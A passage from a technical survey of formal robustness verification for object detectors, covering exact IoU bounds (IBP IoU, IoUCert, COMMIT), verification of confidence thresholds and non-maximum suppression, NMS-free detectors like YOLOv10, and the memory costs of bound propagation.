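If each edge may move by up to $d$, interval arithmetic can prove an IoU of at least 0.5 only up to $d$ = 0.65. The property holds up to $d$ = 1.46, so interval arithmetic fails to verify more than half of the true tolerance. This matters most for small objects, because larger boxes tolerate more movement. For a true box with sides of 100, moving every edge by 1 still leaves an IoU of at least 0.96.

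### Exact limits from the edges

Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, developed IBP IoU to avoid this loss. An existing tool first computes an interval for each edge of the predicted box. IBP IoU then treats IoU as a single function and finds its lowest and highest values over all boxes whose edges lie in those intervals.

This is possible because moving one edge towards its true position raises the IoU, and moving it away lowers it, wherever the other three edges are. To find the highest IoU, the method puts every edge as close to its true position as its interval allows. To find the lowest, it only needs to check the 16 boxes that have each of their four edges at one of the two ends of its interval.

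At the extremes in each direction, the box in the example shrinks to a length of 8, grows to 12, or keeps its length of 10 and shifts by 1, so the 16 boxes give only six different values.

| One direction | Other direction | Shared area | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shrink | shrink | 64 | 100 | 0.640 |
| shrink | shift | 72 | 108 | 0.667 |
| shift | shift | 81 | 119 | 0.681 |
| shrink | grow | 80 | 116 | 0.690 |
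| shift | grow | 90 | 130 | 0.692 |
| grow | grow | 100 | 144 | 0.694 |

The lowest IoU is 0.64, which proves that the overlap stays above the threshold of 0.5. The highest is 1, because the predicted box may coincide with the true one. If the intervals for the left and right edges meet, the box could have no width, and the lower limit is 0. Very loose bounds from the network therefore make the second step pointless.

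Cohen and colleagues tested the method on two small networks that output the four edges of a single box, with no anchor boxes, classes or NMS. One locates a handwritten digit on a black background of 90 × 90 pixels. The other locates a runway in 256 × 256 colour images from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, and has three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. They used 40 images for each network. The method computes the bounds once and does not split the problem, so it needs no time limit.

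The table gives the share of runway images with a proven IoU of at least 0.5 when every pixel value may change by up to 0.0004. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that needs less computation than CROWN, using intervals for the inner layers and CROWN's formulas only for the final bounds.

| Bounds through the network | IoU by interval arithmetic | Exact IoU limits |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0% | 8.3% |
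| CROWN | 25.0% | 97.2% |

Exact IoU limits nearly quadruple the number of proofs with CROWN, but they achieve little with CROWN-IBP and nothing with IBP. The gain also depends on the perturbation. When only the contrast changes, by the smallest amount reported for runways, CROWN proves 69.1% of cases with interval arithmetic and 82.5% with the exact limits. The second step takes negligible time compared with the first.

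These perturbations are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Cohen and colleagues call the runway network a toy model, and they found a weakness in it. Along one landing approach, a brightness change of 0.002 had only a slight effect on most images, but the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 when the aircraft was far from the runway. A distant runway is small in the image, so an error of a few pixels reduces the IoU more.

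Detecting the runway is only the first stage of the landing system Cohen and colleagues have in mind. A second network then locates the runway's corners in the part of the image around the detected box. They combined their results with an earlier verification of such a network. The detection stage tolerated noise of 0.0002 on all the test images, but the second stage tolerated only 0.00000001, so they took the smaller figure as the tolerance of the whole system. They describe this combination as naive, and one reason for caution is that a shifted box changes which part of the image the second network receives.

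### The overlap condition as extra layers

A different approach is to leave the IoU calculation to the verifier. Elboher and colleagues remove the division by rewriting the condition IoU > τ as

$$q = A_I - \tau A_U > 0,$$

where $A_U$ is the combined area. They append layers to the network that compute $A_I$, $A_U$ and finally $q$, and then ask an ordinary verifier to prove that the last number is positive. The original layers stay as they are.

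The rewritten condition, which they call linear, needs only subtraction and multiplication by known constants once the two areas are known. But the overlap's area is its width times its height, and both depend on the network's output, as do the width and height of the predicted box. The verifier still has to bound products of two unknowns, along with the maxima and minima.

Interval arithmetic does no better on $q$ than on the IoU itself. With τ = 0.5 in the running example, it gives $q \ge 64 - 0.5 \times 180 = -26$, while the true minimum is $64 - 0.5 \times 100 = 14$. A verifier that tracks formulas can give a tighter bound because it can preserve how the overlap depends on the predicted box.

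Let $W$ and $H$ be the width and height of the predicted box, both between 8 and 12. The straight line below $\min(z_2, 10)$ is $9 + (z_2-9)/2$, and the straight line above $\max(z_0, 0)$ is $(z_0+1)/2$. Subtracting the second from the first shows that the overlap is at least $4 + W/2$ wide. By the same argument, it is at least $4 + H/2$ high.

The products need flat planes in place of straight lines. If $w$ and $h$ are both at least 8, then $(w-8)(h-8) \ge 0$, which rearranges to $wh \ge 8w + 8h - 64$. Applied to the overlap, this gives $A_I \ge 4W + 4H$. For the predicted box, $(12-W)(H-8) \ge 0$ gives $A_P \le 8W + 12H - 96$. Putting both into $q$ yields

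$$q = 1.5A_I - 0.5A_P - 50 \;\ge\; 2W - 2 \;\ge\; 14.$$

In this case the formulas recover the exact minimum. They usually do not, because the planes fit worse as the intervals widen, but the extra layers can be more precise than interval arithmetic. A verifier can also split the problem into smaller pieces and recompute the planes on each.

Elboher and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on networks like those Cohen and colleagues had used, with a second head to predict the class when a dataset had more than one. Besides digits and runways, they included a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images. The runway network has about 17 million parameters and the other two about 2 million each. They tested 100 images per dataset at 17 perturbation sizes, with a limit of five minutes per query.

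On the traffic signs, raising the overlap threshold τ from 0.5 to 0.6 and then 0.7 reduced the number of verified images from 100 to 84 and then 55, with changes of up to 0.0001 per pixel value. With changes of up to 0.01, the number of counterexamples rose from 4 to 28 and then 58. This is partly because the network's average IoU is 0.73 before any perturbation, so many images have almost no margin at a threshold of 0.7.

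Elboher and colleagues report that their method solves about 70% more queries than IBP IoU. On the digits, their method settled 423 of 680 queries, and the best version of IBP IoU settled 240. But 240 of their method's 423 results are counterexamples, which IBP IoU does not search for. If only proofs are counted, IBP IoU settled more queries, 240 to 183.

The runway results are similar, though the figures conflict. The text gives 434 solved queries, but the table lists 135 proofs and 259 counterexamples, or 394 in total. That row is also 40 queries short of the rows for IBP IoU, so one of its counts is probably 40 too low. Even if all 40 missing queries were proofs, there would be 175 proofs, compared with 263 for IBP IoU.

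The comparison left out the version of IBP IoU that uses full CROWN, which was the strongest in Cohen and colleagues' own tests, because that version did not support the perturbation sizes used. IBP IoU took about a hundredth of a second per query, while the extra layers took an average of 2.7 seconds for digits and 1.6 for runways. These averages can't include the unresolved queries if each of those ran for five minutes.

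The two methods also complement each other. IBP IoU proved 240 of the 680 digit queries, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 240. A query with a valid proof has no counterexample, so these two sets don't overlap, and running both methods would settle at least 480 queries. Someone verifying a single-box detector should therefore search for counterexamples first, then try the fast exact limits, and use the slower complete search only on the queries that remain.

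### From offsets to boxes

Real YOLO detectors output offsets instead of edges. Brückner and colleagues designed IoUCert for this case.

Suppose a verifier has shown that the centre of the predicted box is within 0.5 of (5, 5) in each direction, and that its width and height are between 9 and 11. With an anchor box of side 10, YOLOv2 produces those sizes when the size offsets lie between −0.105 and 0.095. The left edge is the centre minus half the width, so it lies between 4.5 − 5.5 = −1 and 5.5 − 4.5 = 1. The right edge lies between 9 and 11. These are the same intervals as in the earlier example, so IBP IoU would again return 0.64.

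That figure came from the box (1, 1, 9, 9), which cannot occur here because its sides are 8 and the sides must be at least 9. Converting to separate intervals for the edges discards the fact that both edges depend on the same centre and width. The true minimum is 0.81, so at a threshold of 0.75 IoUCert proves the property and IBP IoU doesn't.

IoUCert keeps the connection by expressing the limits on the offsets as limits on sums and differences of edges. Horizontally, the sum of the left and right edges is twice the centre, and their difference is the width:

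$$9 \le z_0 + z_2 \le 11, \qquad 9 \le z_2 - z_0 \le 11.$$

When $z_0$ is plotted against $z_2$, the separate intervals form a square, while these constraints form a diamond with half its area. The vertical edges have their own diamond.

The exponentials and sigmoids don't loosen the bounds in this step. Each one takes a single offset and always increases with it, so applying it to the two ends of the offset's interval gives the exact interval for the result. Ordinary bound propagation would instead have to enclose each curve between straight lines. For an offset between −1 and 1 and an anchor box 10 units wide, the line above the exponential would allow a width of 15.4 at offset 0, where the true width is 10.

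The same reasoning works for the other detectors in the study. SSD, another detector with anchor boxes, computes widths with an exponential but shifts the centre in direct proportion to the offset. The version of YOLOv3 that Brückner and colleagues used multiplies the anchor's width by $(2\sigma(t))^2$, which never exceeds 4, instead of using an exponential. IoUCert needs only a different formula for the interval ends in each case.

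It remains to find the lowest and highest IoU on the two diamonds. Brückner and colleagues prove that both occur at one of a fixed set of points. Within each diamond there are 13 candidates:

- the four corners of the diamond;
- the eight points where its four borders, extended if necessary, meet the lines on which one predicted edge equals the true edge;
- the point at which both edges are correct.

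Combining the 13 horizontal candidates with the 13 vertical ones gives 169 boxes. IoUCert discards any that violate the constraints or have a negative width or height, and computes the IoU of the rest. No other points need checking because, along any border, the IoU only rises, only falls, or stays constant until an edge passes its true position.

In the example, the corners of the horizontal diamond are (0, 9), (1, 10), (−1, 10) and (0, 11). The eight crossing points coincide with these corners, and the last candidate is (0, 10), so only 25 different boxes remain. The boxes with the lowest IoU have sides of 9 and lie entirely inside the true box, so their IoU is 81/100 = 0.81.

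If the upper limit on the overlap is below τ for every box that could be the detector's answer, all inputs in the perturbation set fail, and the verifier can stop.

These limits, which Brückner and colleagues call optimal, are optimal only for the intervals they are computed from. Those intervals treat the four offsets as independent, although a real perturbation might move the centre only when it also enlarges the box. Branch and bound can recover such dependencies by splitting the problem. IoUCert therefore runs inside Venus, a branch-and-bound verifier, as an extra layer that receives the bounds on the network's outputs.

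YOLOv3 required one more change because its layers use LeakyReLU instead of ReLU. LeakyReLU leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant α. As with ReLU, the verifier encloses the function between two straight lines when the input can have either sign. The upper line joins the function's values at the two ends of the input interval. The lower line passes through zero and may have any slope from α to 1.

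Earlier work always used a slope of α. Brückner and colleagues use α when the input interval extends further below zero than above it, and 1 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the lines. With α = 0.1 and an input between −2 and 5, using 1 instead of α reduces the area from 15.75 to 6.3. Their verifier can then adjust the slope by gradient descent. They illustrate the benefit with the area calculation, but do not compare verification times with and without the new rule.

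They tested an SSD with 11.3 million parameters, YOLOv3-tiny models with 8.7 million, and the small YOLOv2 from the verification competition. Unlike the networks in the two earlier studies, these have anchor boxes, and the YOLOv3 models predict boxes on two grids. The SSD and YOLOv3 models detect runways from LARD, in images of 128 × 128 pixels or, for one YOLOv3 model, 64 × 64. Each test used 50 images, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per query on a machine with a recent graphics card. They proved robustness to small changes in brightness or contrast for nearly all the images.

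### Connected coordinates and rotated boxes

Another way to keep coordinates connected is to propagate a set of possible values through the network. *Robustness verification for object detectors using set-based reachability analysis* (Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza, 2025) applies this method to object detectors. According to Brückner and colleagues, it builds on ImageStars. An ImageStar represents infinitely many images as one central image plus weighted combinations of a few others, with linear constraints on the weights. Convolutions and other weighted sums in the network transform the set exactly, so quantities that depend on the same ImageStar weight stay connected.

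Such a connection can tighten the bound, as the running example shows. If the perturbation can only slide the predicted box diagonally, a single weight $t$ between −1 and 1 describes every possible box as $(t, t, 10+t, 10+t)$, and the lowest IoU is 0.68. Separate intervals for the edges also allow the box to shrink, which lowers the bound to 0.64. However, when a ReLU's input can have either sign, the analysis must split the set or enlarge it. Brückner and colleagues count Chowdhury and co-authors' work among the methods that have been tried only on toy models and do not scale to realistic detectors.

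Three-dimensional boxes make the geometry harder because they can also rotate. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) bounds the IoU for detectors that combine a camera with a laser scanner to locate the car in front. Each box has a centre, a width, a height, a length and an angle. The method computes the smallest possible shared volume and the largest possible combined volume separately, then divides the first by the second. To allow for rotation, it draws an outline around all the positions the box could take when seen from above, and subtracts the part that extends beyond the true box.

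This loses precision in the same way as interval arithmetic, but loses less. Suppose the height, vertical position and angle are known exactly, and the view from above matches the example with the centre within 0.5 and sides between 9 and 11. COMMIT's formula then gives a lower bound of 81/144 ≈ 0.56, while the exact minimum is 0.81.

The resulting guarantee is also different because it applies to a smoothed detector, which adds random noise to its input many times and takes the median of each output coordinate, and it holds with 95% confidence. Huang and colleagues tested four detectors in 62 simulated driving scenes, in which the car ahead could turn by up to 30° either way. They certified an IoU of at least 0.5 in 53% of the scenes for one detector, CLOCs, and in none of the scenes for the other three.

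The smoothed CLOCs passed in 98% of the scenes when tested on rotations one by one. The gap between tested and certified results is larger for FocalsConv, which also combines both sensors. With turns of up to 10°, it passed these tests in every scene but was certified in none. Certified figures this far below the tested ones reflect the looseness of the bounds more than the robustness of the detectors, although testing can miss failures between the angles it tries.

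### How much a tighter bound helps

IoUCert's limits on the IoU are clearly tighter than those of the older method, IBP IoU. Brückner and colleagues added IBP IoU to their own verifier and compared the two methods on all the boxes of the SSD model, under a small change in brightness. IoUCert's intervals were 51% to 65% narrower on average, depending on how wide the IBP IoU intervals were.

Verification as a whole hardly got faster. The table shows the mean time per image and the number of subproblems, or branches, that branch and bound examined. The branch counts appear to be totals for all 50 images, since none is below 50.

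| Test | IoUCert's limits | Cohen and colleagues' limits |
|---|---|---|
| SSD, brightness 0.01 | 29.1 s, 66 branches | 30.0 s, 74 branches |
| SSD, brightness 0.05 | 404.5 s, 1,192 branches | 389.6 s, 1,236 branches |
| SSD, contrast 0.02 | 29.7 s, 72 branches | 31.4 s, 84 branches |
| YOLOv2, brightness 0.3 | 39.4 s, 1,096 branches | 38.2 s, 1,102 branches |

Across all the tests, the two methods' times differ by about 5% at most, and the older method is sometimes faster. Brückner and colleagues also report that the new limits avoided more than 95% of branches where the old interval was wider than 0.5. However, under the brightness change for which they measured tightness, the total number of branches fell only from 378 to 370. This may be because they recorded limits for every box, and most boxes probably don't affect the verdict.

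Their explanation is a trade-off. Tighter limits save some branches but make each remaining branch slower. If the older method examines $n$ branches, the new one avoids $s$ of them, and $\Delta c$ is the extra time per branch, the total saving is

$$\Delta t = s\,(c_{\text{IoU}} + c_{\text{net}}) - n\,\Delta c.$$

Here $c_{\text{IoU}}$ is the time the new method spends on the IoU in one branch, and $c_{\text{net}}$ is the time for propagating bounds through the network. For the SSD at a brightness change of 0.05, the table implies about 17 seconds per branch with the new limits and 16 with the old. Avoiding 44 branches saves roughly 750 seconds over the 50 images, but the extra time of about a second in each remaining branch adds about twice that.

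Most of those 16 or 17 seconds must be spent on the network, because a branch takes only about 2 seconds on the much smaller YOLOv2, where the IoU calculation for each box is the same. For these detectors, the bounds that go into the IoU formula, and the time needed to compute them, have therefore replaced the formula itself as the main obstacle.

The choice of IoU bound still matters. The older method in this comparison is already exact for separate edge intervals, and Cohen and colleagues' runway results show how much worse plain interval arithmetic can be when the verifier makes a single pass. Branch and bound makes the choice less important because each split narrows the intervals, which reduces the difference between the methods.

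Changing a layer inside the network affects verification time far more. Brückner and colleagues replaced the max-pooling layers in their SSD and YOLOv3 models with average pooling, which is a weighted sum and needs no approximation. To measure the effect, they trained a second YOLOv3 model for 64 × 64 images that kept max pooling. Its accuracy was almost the same, but at a brightness change of 0.1 its mean verification time was 970 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for the average-pooling model.

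## Verifying which boxes survive: confidence thresholds and non-maximum suppression

A box can fit an object well for every input in the perturbation set and still be missing from the output, because the confidence threshold or non-maximum suppression (NMS) may delete it. A proof that the detector never misses an object therefore has to cover both steps.

### NMS as three rules

Programs run NMS as a loop, which is awkward to reason about, so Liu and colleagues describe its result instead. Let $s_i$ be the confidence score of box $i$, ι the confidence threshold and η the IoU at which one box deletes another. The final list then obeys three rules:

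1. Every kept box has $s_i \ge ι$.
2. If box $i$ has $s_i \ge ι$ but is missing from the list, then some kept box $j$ of the same class has $s_j \ge s_i$ and $\mathrm{IoU}(i,j) \ge η$.
3. Any two kept boxes of the same class have an IoU below η.

Liu and colleagues set ι to 0.25 and η to 0.45, both common choices. They treat the final list of boxes as unique, which is true only if no scores tie. When two overlapping boxes have equal scores, keeping either one satisfies the rules, so a proof should allow for both outcomes.

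The confidence threshold is easier to verify because it compares one score with a constant, much like a classifier's margin. A verifier only has to check whether the score's lower bound is at least 0.25. Rule 2, non-maximum suppression, is harder because it compares two scores with each other and also depends on the overlap between two predicted boxes. The exact IoU limits for single boxes apply when one of the two boxes is the fixed ground truth, but here both boxes can vary, so there are eight varying coordinates instead of four.

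### How a correct box gets deleted

Suppose all boxes have the same top and bottom edges, so only their horizontal extent matters, and only their scores change with the input. A car occupies [0, 10], and a box counts as correct if its IoU with the car is at least 0.5. Box A is [1, 11], with an IoU of 0.82, and box B is [4, 14], with an IoU of 0.43. Both have the class "car", and their IoU with each other is 0.54, high enough for non-maximum suppression to remove the one with the lower score. The verifier has computed a range of 0.60 to 0.75 for A's score and 0.55 to 0.70 for B's.

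Box A is correct for every input, but the score ranges allow A to score 0.62 while box B scores 0.64. In that case, NMS keeps B and deletes A, leaving no box that fits the car well enough to count as a detection.

Even a tiny change that moves B's score from just below A's to just above it lowers the best IoU in the output from 0.82 to 0.43. The change can also affect other boxes. A third box, C, at [7, 17] around a second car, overlaps B with an IoU of 0.54 but A with only 0.25. With scores of 0.66 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.60 for C, NMS keeps A and C and deletes B. If B's score rises to 0.67, NMS keeps B and deletes A and C, so the detector reports one box instead of two.

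Bound propagation handles jumps like these badly, because near a jump the straight lines that enclose the function have to be as far apart as the jump is high. The alternative is to split into cases, but any pair of boxes whose order is undecided may need a split. YOLOv2's 845 boxes form 356,590 pairs, and the 8,400 boxes of a recent YOLO form about 35 million. This is why most verification work covers only the network's raw output or uses networks that return a single box.

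Whether a proof can safely ignore NMS depends on the property. NMS only removes boxes, so if every box that could pass the confidence threshold fits a real object, every box in the final list does too. A proof that no false boxes appear can therefore ignore NMS, as Liu and colleagues' check does. Their check is strict, since it counts B as a false box even if NMS would always delete it. Ignoring NMS is unsound when checking for missing objects, because NMS can delete a correct box. In the example, A is always in the raw output, so a check that the raw output always contains a correct box passes whether or not NMS deletes A.

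The result also depends on the NMS threshold η. If η were 0.6, A and B would both survive, and the detector would find the car but also report a badly placed box. *Learning non-maximum suppression* (Hosang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) points out that a fixed threshold forces a trade-off between finding all the objects and reporting only correct boxes. A detector that deletes almost no duplicates could also pass a disappearance check more easily, so a claim about disappearance means little without the value of η.

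### When the alarm is false

The verifier's ranges show that B might outrank A, but they don't show that it ever does. Suppose the perturbation is a change of brightness $u$ from 0 to 1, and the scores are

$$s_A = 0.60 + 0.15u, \qquad s_B = 0.55 + 0.15u.$$

These scores fill exactly the ranges above, but A's score is 0.05 higher than B's at every brightness, so NMS always deletes B and the detector always finds the car. The false alarm comes from treating the two scores as independent, which allows $s_A - s_B$ to be anything from −0.10 to 0.20.

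The verifier can solve this by bounding the difference between the scores directly. It adds a neuron that computes $s_A - s_B$ and traces its formula back to the input, where the two $u$ terms cancel and leave 0.05. In a real detector, the neuron can subtract the raw outputs that the sigmoid converts into scores. The sigmoid always increases, so the raw outputs have the same order as the scores, and their difference is a weighted sum of the last layer's features. This shortcut is not available if the detector ranks boxes by a product, such as confidence times class score.

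Few pairs of boxes need this treatment. B can wrongly suppress A only if, for some input, B passes the confidence threshold, has A's class, overlaps A by at least η, fits the object badly and scores at least as high as A. Ruling out any one of these conditions is enough to skip the pair.

Splitting also works here, but it takes more effort. With $u$ cut in half, A's lowest score on the first half is 0.60 and B's highest is 0.625, so these bounds don't show which score is higher. With four pieces, B's highest score on the first piece is 0.5875, below A's lowest, and the same gap appears on the other three.

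### IoUCert: every possible winner must be correct

IoUCert, the verifier by Brückner and colleagues, avoids most of this difficulty by assuming that the image contains one object and that the detector returns only its highest-scoring box. It must then compute which boxes could score highest.

For each box, the verifier has a lowest and a highest possible score. At least one box is guaranteed to reach the largest of the lowest scores, so a box that cannot reach this value can never have the highest score. All the others are candidates. In Brückner and colleagues' example, one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. The largest of the lowest scores is 0.7, and both boxes can reach it, so both are candidates.

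IoUCert then bounds each candidate's IoU with the ground truth and reports one of three results:

- "Robust" if every candidate is sure to overlap the object enough and has the right class, and the winning score is sure to pass the threshold.
- "Not robust" if no candidate can overlap enough, if the winning score cannot pass the threshold, or if every candidate has the wrong class.
- "Unknown" in all other cases, after which branch and bound splits the problem.

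If there are very many candidates, the verifier can split immediately and save the time it would have spent on their IoU bounds.

In the example with the car, the guaranteed value is 0.60. Boxes A and B can both reach it, and B's IoU is too low, so the result is "unknown". Splitting the brightness range into four leaves A as the only candidate on each piece, so the result becomes "robust". IoUCert never needs the overlap between A and B, because the result doesn't depend on whether the winner deletes the other box.

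Although a "robust" result also shows that a detector with ordinary NMS still finds the object, a "not robust" result doesn't necessarily mean that such a detector misses it. If a false box far from the car always scores 0.9, and that is always the highest score, IoUCert reports a failure. Ordinary NMS would keep both the false box and A, so the detector would make a false detection but still find the car.

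The single-object assumption rules out most street scenes. With two cars in view, the top box can belong to only one of them, and the other car's box has to survive on its own. Whether it does depends on which boxes overlap it and how they score, and IoUCert leaves out those comparisons. Brückner and colleagues leave multiple objects and their interaction through NMS to future work. They test on images of a single runway and on photographs chosen because they contain a single object.

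### The safe set

Liu and colleagues keep NMS and allow any number of objects, checking one at a time. They first estimate a region $Z$, made up of one interval for each output number, that should contain every output the network can produce over the perturbation set. Because they estimate $Z$ by sampling, this containment holds only with a stated probability. They then use an ordinary proof to cover everything in $Z$.

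The proof looks for a box that no bad box can delete. Let $G$ be the ground-truth box and τ the required overlap. Box $i$ belongs to the safe set if two conditions hold for every output in $Z$:

1. Box $i$ has the right class, $s_i \ge ι$ and $\mathrm{IoU}(i,G) \ge τ$.
2. No box $n$ that could delete box $i$ has $\mathrm{IoU}(n,G) < τ$. Box $n$ could delete box $i$ if it has the right class, $s_n \ge ι$, $s_n \ge s_i$ and $\mathrm{IoU}(i,n) \ge η$.

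Box $i$ may therefore lose to another box, as long as that box also fits the object.

One box in the safe set is enough to prove that the object never disappears. Suppose box $i$ is in the set, but for some output in $Z$ no correct box survives. Box $i$ is correct, so NMS must have deleted it. By rule 2, a kept box $j$ of the same class outranks it and overlaps it by at least η, and by rule 1, box $j$ passes the confidence threshold. Since no correct box survived, box $j$ must fit the object badly. This contradicts condition 2, under which no such box exists.

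The argument doesn't use rule 3, so it also covers versions of NMS that leave some duplicates, provided that every deleted box loses to a kept one.

### Turning the safe set into an optimisation problem

To find safe boxes, Liu and colleagues compute two numbers for each box. The first, $τ_1$, is the box's lowest IoU with the ground truth anywhere in $Z$, or 0 if its class could be wrong or its confidence could fall below the threshold. The second, $τ_2$, is the lowest IoU with the ground truth among all boxes that could suppress it, or 1 if there are none. The box is safe if both numbers are above $τ$. The smaller number is the IoU that the box guarantees, and the largest such value over all boxes is the IoU guaranteed for the object.

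| Box | $τ_1$ | $τ_2$ | Guaranteed IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, scores treated as independent | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| B, scores treated as independent | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| A, lead of 0.05 known | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |
| B, lead of 0.05 known | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

When the verifier treats the scores as independent, the guarantee for the car is 0.43, so the check fails at a threshold of 0.5. Adding the constraint that A always has the highest score raises the guarantee to 0.82.

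Computing the IoU limits means solving an optimisation problem called a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. The continuous unknowns are the output numbers, each limited to its interval. The constraints are quadratic because areas are products of two unknowns. The integer unknowns, which can only be 0 or 1, encode the maxima and minima in the overlap formula.

For example, the width of an overlap is $w = \max(0, E)$, where $E$ is the distance between the inner edges and is negative if the boxes don't meet. With a switch $b$ and a constant $M$ larger than $E$ can ever be in size, the constraints are

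$$w \ge E,\quad w \ge 0,\quad w \le E + Mb,\quad w \le M(1-b).$$

The constraints force $w = E$ when $b$ is 0 and $w = 0$ when $b$ is 1. Gurobi, a commercial solver, tries both values of $b$ and discards whichever is impossible.

The method avoids the division in the IoU by rewriting the condition as Elboher and colleagues do. For a trial value $t$, Gurobi computes the minimum of $A_I - t A_U$, the shared area minus $t$ times the combined area. If the minimum is at least 0, the IoU is always at least $t$. Box A and the car share 9 units of area and cover 11 together, so 0.5 gives 3.5 and 0.75 gives 0.75, and both are valid lower limits. A trial value of 0.875 is too high because it gives −0.625. Halving the remaining range 17 times locates the limit to within 0.00001.

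The method takes 4.9 seconds per object on average because it first discards boxes that cannot affect the result, such as those that can never have the right class.

A reimplementation should follow the definition of the safe set, not the pseudocode in the paper's appendix. The pseudocode separates boxes that certainly have the right class from those that only might, then searches only the uncertain group for possible deleters. B is always a "car", so the pseudocode taken literally would never compare it with A and would declare A safe. Brückner and colleagues call the method's certificates unsound even for small models. Any guarantee based on sampling is unsound in the strict sense, but this gap would be a separate error in the part of the method that is supposed to be exact.

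### Why the safe set can be empty for a safe detector

The safe set can be empty because $Z$ bounds each output with a separate interval. This loses the connection between A's score and B's, which produces the false alarm described above.

Liu and colleagues try to fix this by estimating how close the network can come to each bad output the solver finds, then removing a ball of that radius around it from $Z$. Suppose the solver returns the scores 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B. The nearest pair the network can produce is 0.675 and 0.625, at a distance of 0.106. A ball of this radius contains every pair in $Z$ with B at or above A, so a single cut removes the false alarm. But the solver may instead return 0.65 for both, since the car is lost either way. The radius is then only 0.035, and most of the false region remains. With many thousands of outputs instead of two, one ball is even less likely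 to be enough.

The second cause is the definition itself. Condition 2 tests whether B could delete A, but not whether B survives long enough to do so. If box C from the earlier example always scores at least 0.8, it deletes B before B can delete anything. A then survives for every input but is not in the safe set. Recognising this would require following chains of deletions, which the two-box condition is designed to avoid.

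Finally, the safe set can be empty because different boxes detect the object for different inputs, as in the earlier example of an object near a cell border. Splitting the perturbation set can help here too.

### Detectors without NMS

The simplest way to deal with NMS would be to use a detector that doesn't need it. *YOLOv10* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces the need for NMS to training. YOLO detectors usually train on several boxes per object, which gives the network more to learn from but also teaches it to return duplicates. YOLOv10 adds a second head that learns from only one box per object, and uses only that head at run time.

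To choose that one box, training compares the candidates by

$$m = p^{α} \cdot \mathrm{IoU}^{β},$$

where $p$ is the class score and the default exponents are α = 0.5 and β = 6. Only boxes whose grid point lies inside the object are eligible. If A and B have equal class scores, A's value is 48 times B's. A becomes the match, and the network learns to give B a low score.

This matching happens only in training, so a verifier doesn't have to model it. At run time, B can no longer delete A, so proving that the car does not disappear only requires showing that some box has the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap.

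A property that forbids duplicates is harder to verify without NMS. With NMS, rule 3 limits the overlap between reported boxes of the same class for every possible input, whatever the network outputs. A detector without NMS has only learned to avoid duplicates. If B still scores 0.55, it appears in the output next to A. A proof that there are no duplicates must therefore show that the scores of B and every other unwanted box stay below the threshold.

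YOLO26's one-to-one head still ranks boxes by score and returns at most 300 detections. A correct box could in principle drop out because 300 others outrank it. This is unlikely in practice, but if a verifier's bounds are loose, it may find that thousands of boxes could pass the threshold, and it then has to rule out that 300 of them outrank the correct one. Jocher and colleagues add that some systems used to run YOLO26 do not support this selection step. Exporting the model to one of them automatically switches it to the other head, which needs NMS, so a proof about the one-to-one head no longer applies.

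One-to-one training also requires the network to score one cell high and its neighbours low, even though they all cover nearly the same part of the image. Wang and colleagues found that their smallest model loses 1.0 point of accuracy compared with the same model trained for NMS, while their largest loses nothing. They attribute the difference to the small model's features, which are too similar from cell to cell. One-to-one training might also reduce robustness. A detector with NMS often has several good boxes for an object, so another can replace one that fails, whereas a one-to-one head is trained to give only one box a high score. This concern is plausible, but Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy and speed.

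DETR, the detector that popularized one-to-one matching, moves the competition between boxes from a short program that runs after the network into the network itself. It has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, each of which returns one box or nothing. Training pairs slots with objects to minimize the total mismatch. At run time, the slots exchange information through attention layers, which helps them avoid producing duplicate boxes for the same object.

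This is hardly an improvement for a verifier. An attention layer computes a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on the input. The computation requires products of unknowns, exponentials and a division, the same operations that make IoU difficult, but for far more numbers. On a grid of 20 × 20 cells, each of the 400 positions has a weight for every position, which makes 160,000 weights in a single attention unit. Brückner and colleagues list attention layers and detection heads without anchor boxes among the components that remain highly challenging for current verifiers.

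YOLOv10 also uses attention, but only on its coarsest grid and for half of the features there. Unlike DETR, it doesn't need attention to avoid duplicates; Wang and colleagues added it to raise accuracy. They also tested one-to-one training on an unmodified YOLOv8, which has no attention. Accuracy fell from 44.9 to 44.3 points for the small version and from 50.6 to 50.3 for the medium version. Someone who can choose the detector before verifying it can therefore avoid both NMS and attention and lose only about half a point of accuracy.

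## Running verifiers on the backbone: memory, loose bounds and benchmark results

Every method for checking IoU or box selection starts from bounds on the network's outputs. A verifier computes these bounds by working through the backbone, which is harder for a detector than for a classifier because the images and the output are both much larger.

### Memory

CROWN and its relatives describe each output by a formula, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The verifier has to store the weights, which form a table with one row per output and one column per input value. At four bytes per number, the tables have these sizes:

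| Network | Rows | Columns | Size of one table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 10 | 3,072 | 0.0001 GB |
| Small YOLOv2 in the competition | 21,125 | 8,112 | 0.7 GB |
| YOLOv2, 416 × 416 pixels | 21,125 | 519,168 | 44 GB |
| YOLOv3, 416 × 416 pixels | 904,995 | 519,168 | 1,879 GB |
| YOLO26, 640 × 640 pixels | 705,600 | 1,228,800 | 3,468 GB |

A verifier needs one table for the lower bounds and another for the upper bounds. The graphics card that most teams used in the 2026 competition has 24 gigabytes of memory. It easily holds both tables for the competition's small YOLO, but a single table for YOLO26 would fill 145 of these cards.

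The tables can be even larger partway through the computation. The formulas pass back from the output one layer at a time, so the tables temporarily have a column for each neuron of an inner layer. YOLOv2's first layer computes 32 values for each of the 416 × 416 pixels, or about 5.5 million values. A table linking the outputs to this layer takes 468 gigabytes, over ten times as much as the table for the input.

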